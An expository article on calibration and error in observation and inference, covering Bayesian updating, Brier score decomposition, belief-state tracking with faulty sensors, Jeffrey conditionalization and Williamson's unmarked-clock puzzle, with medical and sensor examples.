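# How a Capable Agent Should Reason About Its Own Errors of Observation and Inference

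## What does it mean to be calibrated about one's own errors?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is broadly anything that gathers information and acts on it, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. No agent observes all of its surroundings. It draws conclusions that go beyond its samples, instrument readings, memories and reports, so it will sometimes be wrong. Epistemology (the study of knowledge and belief), statistics and artificial intelligence research all examine how an agent should allow for its own mistakes when making decisions. Much of that work concerns calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and how often it is right.

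### Three places where error enters

For example, a doctor who diagnoses a patient from a scan can go wrong at three points.

An instrument can give a false reading. A case report, *Aortic Pseudo-dissection*, describes a patient whose CT scan seemed to show a tear in the wall of the aorta, which usually requires emergency surgery. Asthma drugs had sped up her heart, and its motion had left a mark on the image that looked like a tear. An ultrasound just before the operation found no tear, and the surgeons cancelled the repair.

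An observer can also misidentify what an instrument has recorded. *Solitary pulmonary nodule and 18F-FDG PET/CT. Part 1* reports that about 20% of "suspicious nodules" on chest X-rays may not be lung nodules but rib fractures, warts, electrodes or nipples. In these cases the machine has worked correctly, but the doctor has mistaken something else, such as a nipple, for a growth in the lung.

Finally, the observer can know exactly what the reading is and still draw a bad inference from it. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary care practitioners about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test for it catches every case (100% sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy people (95% specificity). The practitioners had to estimate how likely it is that someone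 who tests positive has the disease. Their median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, got the same median from 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

Radiologists have tried to count their errors along similar lines. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate at 3–5% of studies and attributes 60–80% of errors to perception (missing an abnormality that is visible in retrospect) and the rest to misinterpretation. Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, regroup an older set of 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre. They class 70% as failures to detect a finding, 13% as failures to understand what a detected finding means, and 16% as coming from the data.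 The data group includes visible abnormalities outside the area of interest (7%), earlier scans that the radiologist did not consult (5%), a wrong or incomplete patient history (2%) and faulty technique (2%). These shares cover only errors that colleagues discovered and brought to a case conference. Artefacts that nobody recognised are therefore not counted, so the figure for technique may well be too low.

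The border between misidentifying and misjudging is also less sharp than the percentages suggest. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of missed findings, reports a study in which observers had looked directly at about 90% of the targets they missed. Researchers usually use how long an observer's eyes rested on a target to decide whether the observer failed to recognise it or recognised and dismissed it. According to the review, a single cut-off time may misclassify some cases. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A second kind of scan exposes a motion artefact, and a colleague's fresh look may recognise the nipple, but neither helps a doctor who does the arithmetic wrong.

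### Credence, Bayes' rule and coherence

To do that arithmetic one needs degrees of belief. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), which one treats as a probability. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). Bayes' rule follows from that definition. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

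P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence E arrives. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E if H is true. P(E) is the probability of E whether or not H is true. On the standard Bayesian account, an agent that learns E and nothing else should move its credence in H from P(H) to P(H | E).

The survey question is easier to answer by counting people. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 who don't have it, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So of the roughly 51 people who test positive, only one, or about 2%, is ill. The practitioners who answered 95% had in effect reported the test's specificity and left out how rare the disease is.

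Coherence means that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability. For example, credences in a claim and in its negation must add up to 1. Someone with credence 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain would pay 51 cents for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins, spending $1.02 to collect $1 whatever the weather. Less obviously, a prior must equal the average of the credences one would have after each possible result, weighted by how probable each result is. So if a positive result would raise a credence, a negative one must lower it.

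Practitioners' estimates of breast cancer risk show why coherence is worth having, but also that an agent can update correctly from a bad prior and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners about a 45-year-old woman without symptoms or special risk factors. The median estimates of her probability of breast cancer were 5% before a mammogram, 50% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. No single person could coherently hold all three credences without being sure that the mammogram would be negative. The first two fit together fairly well, though. According to the evidence the survey team assembled, a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 13 to 33, which would raise a prior of 5% to between 41% and 63%. The practitioners' error was in the prior. The true probability is 0.2–0.3% before the test and 3–9% after a positive result.

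### Calibration, and why it is not enough

An agent is calibrated when its credences match how often its claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence should be true. This differs from coherence, which concerns how credences fit each other. Calibration is a property of a collection of judgments, since a single claim is either true or false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes calibration with a curve that gives the objective probability y that a claim is true when the agent believes it to degree x. A perfectly calibrated agent has y = x at every level of confidence. An agent that is right 70% of the time when it is 90% sure is overconfident, and its curve runs below the line y = x at that point. Psychologists who measure such curves find that people tend to be overconfident when their confidence is high, as in eyewitness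 testimony, although the curves also vary with the person, the profession and the circumstances.

An agent can easily be calibrated without being useful. Suppose two radiologists estimate the probability of a tumour for each scan in a large set, half of which show one. Amy says 0.5 every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because half of those scans do show a tumour. Ben says 0.9 for half the scans and 0.1 for the rest, and tumours appear in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. He is perfectly calibrated too, but anyone would prefer his estimates because they help identify which scans show a tumour.

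The Brier score puts a number on the difference. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

B = (1/N) × Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²,

where pₜ is the forecast for case t, yₜ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and N is the number of cases. Zero is perfect. Amy is always 0.5 away from the truth, so she scores 0.25. Ben is 0.1 away in nine cases out of ten and 0.9 away in the tenth, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The score also leaves no room for gaming. A forecaster with real credence p who announces q instead can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and this is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

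In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out as

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Forecasts with the same value form a group. Pₖ is the forecast in group k, fₖ is the frequency of the event in that group, and f is the base rate, the frequency of the event over all cases. Reliability is the average of (fₖ − Pₖ)² over all forecasts. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so a perfectly reliable forecaster has a reliability term of 0. Resolution is the average of (fₖ − f)², which grows as the forecasts sort cases into groups whose event frequencies are further from the base rate. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, and the forecaster can't affect it. Amy's score is 0 − 0 + 0.25 and Ben's is 0 − 0.16 +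 0.25.

Siegert also shows that the reliability term equals the improvement a forecaster would get by replacing each forecast with the actual frequency of the event when that forecast is given. Cara makes the same calls as Ben but states them with certainty, as 1 or 0, and scores 0.10. Replacing her forecasts with 0.9 and 0.1 would bring her score to 0.09, so her reliability term is 0.01. Although she is the only badly calibrated radiologist so far, her forecasts are far more useful than Amy's. Cara's overconfidence is easy to correct once somebody has measured it, but Amy needs more information to distinguish one scan from another. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves more generally that every proper score splits in this way and that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution term.

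Ben knows that he errs in 10% of cases, but he is equally sure of every answer, so he has no idea which 10%. He lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Dan, the last of the four, is right as often as Ben, but he is 99% sure of half his answers and 81% sure of the rest, and his accuracy on each half matches his confidence.

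| Radiologist | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC for own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Dan | 0.99, 0.81, 0.19, 0.01 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.75 |

Dan's advantage over Ben barely shows in the Brier score, but it would be obvious to a hospital with time for second readings. Each man makes about 20 mistakes in 200 scans. If a colleague rechecks 100 of Ben's reports, she has to pick them at random and will find about 10 of his mistakes. If she rechecks the 100 reports Dan is less sure of, she will find 19 of his.

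Real forecasts seldom take only four values, so analysts round them into bins. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that the resulting estimates of the three terms are biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of one person's calibration curve for one claim in one set of circumstances. Some theorems also address which agents can become calibrated at all.

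### First-order and higher-order evidence

A calibration curve averages over circumstances, so it can hide miscalibration in particular ones. For example, a doctor might be 90% sure of every diagnosis she makes. She is right 95% of the time on the three quarters of her shifts when she is rested, and 75% of the time on the others, when she is exhausted. Over the year she is right in 90% of cases, so her record is perfectly calibrated, even though she is overconfident by 15 points whenever she is exhausted.

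What she should do about that depends on the difference between two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the question at issue, as the lab results, the scan and the patient's symptoms do. Higher-order evidence bears on whether one has identified or weighed one's evidence correctly. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism (a blocked blood vessel) when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Her lack of sleep has no bearing on the patient's blood vessels, but it makes it more likely that she misread the lab tests, or that she read them correctly and misjudged what they support. These are the second and third places where error can enter.

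News of a faulty instrument is a little different because it matters to everyone who relies on the instrument. If a cloth looks red and one then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, the cloth's appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour for anyone who sees it. Similarly, the racing heart behind the false aortic tear gave any doctor who read that scan reason to discount it. But the sleepless night counts only against the conclusions of the doctor who had it. A rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests would have no reason to reconsider.

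Some philosophers compare a person's beliefs to the readings of a measuring instrument. People trust a thermometer's reading to the degree that they think the thermometer is reliable, and a person can likewise trust her beliefs to the degree that her record and present condition warrant. The analogy shows why calibration matters to self-doubt, but it doesn't explain how a doctor at the end of a 36-hour shift can estimate her own reliability when she has only her tired judgment to do it with.

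### Acting on partial information

Bad calibration is probably a bigger problem for an agent that acts than for one that only holds opinions, because an agent that acts has to decide when it knows enough. Suppose that leaving a disease untreated does nine times as much harm as treating a healthy person. Treatment is then better whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%, so the survey's two answers, 2% and 95%, lead to opposite decisions about the same patient. Confidence also affects whether an agent keeps investigating. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* links overconfidence in doctors to dismissing alternatives too early and ordering fewer tests, and suggests that underconfidence in a correct diagnosis could lead to unnecessary testing and delay.

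*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) that plan, use tools and act over many steps. It shows that an agent can be calibrated about each step without being calibrated about the whole task, because errors at different steps tend to be connected. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the task succeeds 35% of the time. If the errors all fall in the same attempts, it succeeds 90% of the time. If every attempt contains exactly one error, it never succeeds, even though 90% confidence in each step is still perfectly calibrated. The paper also notes that some of the uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing surroundings, and that the model cannot estimate this part by introspection. To estimate it, an agent needs some account of how its tools behave,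 including when they are broken.

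## How should an agent update on an observation that may be wrong?

An agent that relies on an instrument needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each possible reading in each possible state of the world, including states in which the instrument is faulty. For example, suppose that a sensor watches a pipe for leaks. Its alarm sounds in 95% of the hours in which the pipe is leaking and in 5% of the hours in which it is not. At any given time, 1% of such pipes are leaking. If the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives

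P(leak | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 16%.

The agent updates here on the fact that the alarm sounded, which it can take as practically certain. The 95% and 5% figures capture all its doubts about the sensor, and only their ratio affects the update. An alarm is 19 times as likely if there is a leak, so hearing one multiplies the odds of a leak by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. An hour of silence divides the odds by 19.

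### Tracking a state that changes

A pipe that was sound an hour ago may be leaking now, so an agent that takes a reading every hour also has to model how the pipe changes. Say that a sound pipe has a 1% chance of springing a leak in any hour, and that a leak never stops on its own. At each reading the agent first predicts, working out how probable each state has become since the last reading. It then weighs each state by the likelihood of the new reading in that state. Finally it normalises, dividing by the total so that the credences add up to 1. Write b(s) for the credence in state s, T(s′ | s) for the probability that s turns into s′, and Z(o | s′) for the probability of reading o in state s′. Then

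predicted b(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s) × b(s)

new b(s′) = Z(o | s′) × predicted b(s′) / Σ Z(o | s″) × predicted b(s″),

where the last sum runs over all states s″. After one alarm the credence in a leak is 16.1%. An hour later, prediction raises it to 16.9%. If the alarm sounds again, the weights are 0.169 × 0.95 = 0.161 for a leak and 0.831 × 0.05 = 0.042 for no leak, and dividing by their sum gives 79%. If the sensor is silent in the third hour, the credence falls back to 17%.

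The result is a belief state, the agent's probabilities over the possible states of its surroundings given everything it has observed. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes the role of belief states in the standard theory of acting on partial information, where T and Z may also depend on what the agent does. If the model is right, the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision, so the agent could delete its log of past readings and still choose as well as before. Agents built on language models usually keep the log instead, without explicit probabilities. Choosing the best action for every belief state is much harder than updating, and exact solutions can't be computed in practice for most problems of realistic size.

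The prediction step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder admit that an earlier version of their own algorithm accidentally left it out, which gives wrong answers whenever the hidden state can change. The error is worst after a long silence. Without prediction, each silent hour divides the odds of a leak by 19, so after ten silent hours it would take ten alarms in a row to bring the credence back to 1%. With prediction, a single alarm after the same silence raises the credence to 17%, because the pipe may have burst in the last hour.

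### Errors that readings share

Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way assumes that, given the state of the pipe, each error is independent of the others. A broken sensor violates that assumption because it makes the same error every time. Suppose that a sensor answers yes or no to a question whose answer doesn't change. It is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, but there is a 1% chance that it is stuck on yes. The likelihood ratio of n yes readings in a row is then

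(0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01).

The last two columns of the table assume that the agent began with a credence of 50% that the true answer is yes.

| Yes readings in a row | Likelihood ratio if the sensor cannot stick | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance that it is stuck | Credence that the answer is yes | Credence that the sensor is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 | 89% | 2% |
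| 3 | 729 | 67 | 98.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 | 97% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 13 | 93% | 14% |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 | 60% | 80% |

The ratio peaks after three readings and then declines. An agent that started at 1% instead of 50% could not get above 40%, no matter how many unanimous readings it took from this sensor.

The ratio can never exceed 100 because there is a 1% chance that the sensor is stuck and would read yes whatever the truth is. It declines because a working sensor is only 90% accurate. Even if the true answer is yes, a working sensor would give twenty yes readings in a row only 12% of the time, whereas a stuck one always would. If a working sensor never missed a true yes, the ratio would rise towards 100 without declining. If one of the twenty readings were a no, the sensor could not be stuck on yes, and the ratio would be about 10¹⁷ instead of 13.

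In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) find that confidence rises and then falls as agreeing measurements accumulate, wherever a rare hidden failure can affect all the measurements at once. In their simplest case, a Roman pot comes from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay errs 30% of the time, but 1% of pots come from makers who added the element it detects, and these test positive 90% of the time whatever their origin. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests, then falls towards 50% as more tests come back positive.

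Gunn and colleagues apply the same analysis to police line-ups. They take their error rates from an experiment in which witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time, and they estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. Suppose 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Then, for a suspect who is initially 50% likely to be guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% confidence. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant if they voted unanimously to condemn him.

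Both the frequency of biased line-ups and their effect on witnesses are assumptions, and Gunn and colleagues warn that their curves for the court are probably not exactly right, since judges talk to each other. The shape of the curve also depends on the kind of failure. If the test still gives a little information about a contaminated pot's origin, confidence dips and then climbs back towards certainty as results accumulate. If it gives none, and 80% of contaminated pots are British, confidence settles at 80%. The position of the peak is therefore unreliable. The ceiling on confidence is more robust because it requires only a fault that produces the same reading whatever the truth is.

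Repetition has a similar limit in computing. Cryptographic programs check whether a number is prime with a test that catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. In theory, repeating the test 64 times cuts the risk of accepting a non-prime to 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that after a month in ordinary memory, the chance that a stray error has flipped a bit and made the program accept every non-prime is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk, and it can be reduced by error-correcting memory but not by more repetitions. Likewise, the agent with the sensor would learn more from testing it once on a question whose answer is certainly no than from taking another twenty readings.

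The agent can represent all of this in a belief state by including the sensor's condition in the hidden state. There are then four possibilities instead of two (yes or no, working or stuck), and the agent updates them together with the same three steps.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

So far the agent has known exactly which reading it got. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, considers a case where the agent is unsure of the reading. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure it is positive.

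The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If an experience changes the agent's credences in these possibilities, then for any hypothesis H

P_new(H) = Σ P_old(H | Eᵢ) × P_new(Eᵢ).

The agent works out how confident it would be in H if it were certain of each possibility Eᵢ, then averages the results, weighting each by how probable Eᵢ now is. This rule, called Jeffrey conditionalization, is correct only if the experience leaves the agent's credences conditional on each Eᵢ unchanged, a condition called rigidity. When one possibility becomes certain, the rule reduces to ordinary updating. In *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, Roush (2017) uses the same weighted average for uncertain evidence about one's own reliability.

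In Jacobs's example, the probability of disease is 15.4% after a definite positive and 0.1% after a definite negative. If the agent is 80% sure the result was positive, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%.

Virtual evidence, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, instead treats the glimpse in the dark as an observation with its own likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule as usual. If "80% sure" means that the glimpse was four times as likely given a positive result as given a negative one (0.8 against 0.2), the probability of disease is only 3%.

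The gap arises because "80%" has two meanings. In Jeffrey's rule, it is the agent's final credence after taking everything into account. In Pearl's method, it describes the strength of the glimpse alone. Before the glimpse, the agent should have given a positive result a probability of only about 6%. A glimpse that multiplies the odds by four raises this to 20%, and putting 20% into Jeffrey's rule also gives 3%. To end up 80% sure of a positive result, the agent would need a glimpse about 64 times as likely given a positive result as given a negative one.

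An agent that receives a probability from someone else therefore has to find out whether it already includes the base rate. If a technician's "80% positive" already allows for how rare positives are, Pearl's method would count that rarity twice. If the technician was describing only how the strip looked, Jeffrey's rule would ignore the rarity, which resembles the practitioners' mistake when they answered 95% instead of 2%.

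Jacobs prefers to separate the rules by purpose. He sees Jeffrey's as correction, for when an agent has to accept a surprising new state of affairs, and Pearl's as improvement, for when it adds evidence to what it already believes. He concedes that this guidance is vague. A follow-up, *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021), makes the contrast precise by proving that Pearl's rule increases the probability that the agent's credences give to the evidence, while Jeffrey's reduces the mismatch between the agent's predictions and the probabilities it now has to accept. An agent still has to decide which of these results it wants.

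### Whether the order of updates matters

Critics have long objected that the results of Jeffrey's rule depend on the order of the updates. If one experience sets the credence in a claim to 0.8 and the next sets it to 0.9, the agent finishes at 0.9. If the order is reversed, it finishes at 0.8. But a detective's conclusion should hardly depend on whether she finds the weapon before or after hearing the alibi.

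Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, accepts a reply that Marc Lange gave in 2000, that swapping the credences you reach after two observations is different from swapping the observations. Suppose you look twice at a jellybean in dim light. The first glance raises your credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and the second raises it to 0.9. The first glance multiplied the odds by 36 and the second by 2.25. Now suppose your credence instead goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and then down to 0.8. The first glance must have multiplied the odds by 81, and the second must have counted against red. These are different glances, so they can lead to a different conclusion. If you swap the original glances and keep their factors, you reach 0.9 either way, because 36 × 2.25 = 2.25 × 36.

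Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that each experience should come with such a factor, known as a Bayes factor, instead of a final credence. The order of experiences then doesn't matter, as in Pearl's method. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg apply the same requirement to other people's opinions. If it shouldn't matter which of two newspaper columnists one reads first, this strongly favours a particular way of merging one's own 40% credence with a columnist's 80%, which differs from averaging them to 60%.

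But fixed factors cause trouble when an experience repeats. In an example from *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a blog post that adapts an older objection to Field, a glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room raises your credence that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4. If each further identical glimpse multiplied the odds by the same factor, the second would take you to 0.64 and the fourth to 0.93, and you could become almost certain of the colour just by staring. As with the stuck sensor, the errors are far from independent, because whatever misled you in the first glimpse, such as the dim light, also affects the second. Trpin (2019) warns in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* that even when rigidity holds, a series of uncertain observations, none of them misleading, can foreseeably lead an agent that uses Jeffrey's rule to near certainty in something false.

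### Where the inputs come from

Jeffrey's rule takes the new credences in the partition as given, so an agent can't use it to work out how an experience should change those credences. Jeffrey thought this was a matter for psychology, since the inputs come from unconscious processes that are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg disagrees, arguing that someone who smells strawberries and becomes more confident in Marxism has surely made a mistake.

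A good answer should let background doubts, such as a suspicion that the lamp is red, affect how much an experience counts. Christensen objected in 1992 that Field's proposal doesn't allow this, because the experience alone fixes how much it counts, and the only background belief that affects the result is the prior credence in the claim itself.

Weisberg argues that Jeffrey's rule can prevent you from undoing an update when you later learn that the observation was unreliable. Suppose you glance at a jellybean and your credence that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Then you notice that the light is red-tinted, so your credence should return to 0.1. Before the glance, you treated the colour of the light as independent of the colour of the bean, so P(tinted | red) and P(tinted | not red) both equalled P(tinted). If you update on the glance by applying Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and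 "not red", these conditional credences stay fixed, a property called rigidity. The light and the bean therefore remain independent, and learning that the light is tinted cannot lower your credence in red from 0.9.

Noticing the light first doesn't help either. Carl Wagner showed in 2002 that, under mild assumptions, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each has the same Bayes factors in both orders. So for order not to matter, the look of the bean must multiply the odds of red by 81 even for someone who already knows about the lamp. Weisberg concludes that an agent using Jeffrey's rule must choose between making order irrelevant and letting background beliefs undercut the evidence of the senses. He argues that the same choice arises in ordinary updating on certain evidence if each experience always makes the same claim certain.

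The usual reply is that Weisberg chose the wrong partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, points out that rigidity clearly fails for "red" and "not red", because the glance ought to create a connection between the bean and the light. He argues that on a suitable partition, later discoveries can undercut the evidence as they should. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* makes the same point about the tablecloth.

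Suppose that one bean in ten is red and that the light is tinted 1% of the time. In white light only red beans look red, and in tinted light every bean does. Out of 1,000 cases, 109 beans look red: 99 red beans in white light, 1 red bean in tinted light and 9 other beans in tinted light. So when a bean looks red, the agent's credence that the bean is red rises from 10% to 100/109, or about 92%, and its credence that the light is tinted rises from 1% to about 9%. If the agent then notices the tint, only the ten tinted cases remain, one of which has a red bean, so its credence that the bean is red returns to 10%. If it notices the tint first, that credence stays at 10% when the bean looks red. The agent can doubt the light from the start and still reach the same credence in either order because it includes the light among the things it is uncertain about.

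Weisberg anticipated this move and thinks it saves the rule only by making it trivial. On a fine enough partition, any change of mind counts as an instance of Jeffrey's rule, so the method for choosing the inputs determines how beliefs change. He also thinks any proposition one might choose is open to doubt. A neurologist could tell you that you are a poor judge of your own experiences of colour, which would undermine even "The bean looks red to me", a proposition that worries about lamps don't seem to affect.

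Philosophers still disagree about how much of the argument holds. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, sees no problem for the rule, and Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also rejects the argument. Brian Miller holds that updating is only one part of the Bayesian account of perception and that the other part can create the missing connection between bean and lamp. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts Weisberg's point and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on one's theories. His rule includes ordinary updating as a special case. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* grants that the jellybean example fails but holds that this makes the question of where the inputs come from more pressing.

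That last verdict seems right. The reply about partitions refutes the claim that undercutting is impossible, but it doesn't give the agent a method for turning an experience into numbers. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* suggests that there may be no general method. A doubt about the lamp matters because a green cloth is likely to produce a certain experience in white light but not in coloured light. To use that fact, an agent must be able to describe the experience and assign it a probability in advance, but Jeffrey designed his rule for agents that cannot describe their experiences so exactly.

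An agent is in a better position when its instrument leaves a definite record, such as a number in a log, because it can update on the record and put its doubts about lamps and wiring into the observation model, as long as it can tell what the record is. The main remaining risk is a fault that nobody thought to include in the model. Omitting a fault in effect gives it a credence of 0, which Bayes' rule can never raise, however strange the readings become. For example, an agent whose model has no "stuck" state would grow more certain with each of fifty yes readings in a row.

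## What if an agent cannot tell exactly what it has observed?

An agent can normally tell whether a log entry is 20 or 21, but observation by eye is less definite. Someone who glances at a distant tower can see that it is more than 20 metres tall and less than 200, but she would struggle to say exactly which heights her glance has ruled out. She therefore can't say exactly what her evidence is, which is a problem if she wants to apply Bayes' rule.

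### The unmarked clock

The standard example, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is a clock with a blank face and a single hand, which an observer has to read from some distance away. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013), the hand can point at any of a large number of positions, but 60 are enough here, numbered 0 to 59. Suppose the hand is at 20. The observer can see that it isn't at 15 or 22, but she can't tell 20 from the positions next to it, so for all she knows the hand is at 19, 20 or 21.

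According to Williamson, knowledge in such cases requires a margin for error. If the observer concluded that the hand was not at 21, she would be right only by luck, because she couldn't have told the difference if it had been. When the hand is at n, the most she can know is that it is at n − 1, n or n + 1.

This range depends on where the hand is. If the hand were at 21, she would know that it was at 20, 21 or 22. When it is at 20, she can't rule out 21, so she also can't rule out that what she knows is "20, 21 or 22". Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows, so the observer has definite evidence ("19, 20 or 21") without being certain that this is her evidence.

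Her evidence makes it improbable that she knows the hand is between 19 and 21. She knows this only if the hand is at 20, because from any other position her range would have a different centre. Her credence in each of the three positions should be one third, so the probability that she knows this is also one third. With a margin of h positions on each side, the probability is 1/(2h + 1). On a clock with 6,000 positions, the same eyesight gives a margin of about 100 positions and a probability of 0.5%. Williamson calls this improbable knowing. It is an extreme exception to the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it.

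Stricter standards for knowledge widen the margin, which lowers the probability of knowing even further. Williamson also considers an observer who is unsure how wide her margin is. If the margin is equally likely to be wider or narrower than its true value, the probability that she knows is at most one half. He extends the argument to belief, concluding that it can be rational to believe something even when, on one's evidence, it is almost certain that believing it is not rational.

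Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that not all inexact knowledge needs a margin for error. Williamson's argument fails when the quantity has the same value in all similar situations, as a clock hand's position would if someone had welded the hand in place. An ordinary hand could easily have been one position further on, so the objection does not apply to the clock example.

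### An observer who loses every bet

Suppose someone offers the observer even-odds bets on whether the hand is at an odd or an even position. When it is at 20, two of her three possibilities (19 and 21) are odd, so she is two-thirds confident of "odd", bets on it and loses. When it is at 21, two of the three are even, so she bets on "even" and loses again. The neighbours of every position have the opposite parity, so her evidence always gives a probability of 2/3 to the wrong answer. She loses every bet by following her evidence perfectly, whereas someone who never looked at the clock would win about half.

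An observer who understood this in advance would pay not to look. This is surprising because, in standard decision theory, an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free information before it decides. The proof assumes that the possible bodies of evidence don't overlap, so that the agent always knows which one it has, but here "19, 20 or 21" overlaps with "20, 21 or 22".

The result for parity depends on the width of the margin. Suppose the margin is two positions and the true position is 20. The observer's evidence then leaves 18 to 22 open, and three of those five positions are even. The same pattern holds at every position, so she wins every bet on parity. But a bookmaker who knew her margin could paint the positions in alternating pairs, two red and then two blue, and offer bets on the colour instead. On her evidence, the wrong colour would then have a probability of 3/5 at every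 position.

With a margin of one, the observer is still perfectly calibrated about individual positions. At every glance, she gives a credence of one third to each of three claims of the form "The hand is at 20", exactly one of which is true, and zero to the other 57, which are all false. Yet the claims about parity to which she gives a credence of two thirds are never true, even though she gets those credences by adding up her credences in individual positions.

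The philosopher Sophie Horowitz described a similar case in 2014. A dart lands on a point of a grid, and the thrower can't distinguish that point from the four next to it. She should be 80% confident that it landed on one of those four. But if it did, the points she can't rule out are that point and its own four neighbors. Only one of these five is among the original four, so she should be only 20% confident of the same claim. She should therefore be 80% confident of the claim and also 80% confident that her credence in it ought to be 20%. Philosophers dispute whether this mismatch, called epistemic akrasia, can be rational. Horowitz thinks it usually isn't, but she makes an exception for the dartboard because the thrower can foresee that her evidence about such claims will mislead her.

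### Deferring to the rational credence

An agent that is unsure what its evidence supports might still treat the ideally rational credence as it would treat an expert's opinion. Write Cr(H) for the agent's credence in H and Pr(H) for the credence that would be ideally rational in its situation. A principle called Rational Reflection then requires

Cr(H | Pr(H) = x) = x.

In *Rational Reflection*, Christensen (2010) motivates the principle with two people who are each 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that 70% is exactly right, but she has no reason to think it too high rather than too low, so she can keep it. Brayden is a Republican who learns that he almost always exaggerates the probability of unpleasant outcomes, so he should lower his confidence.

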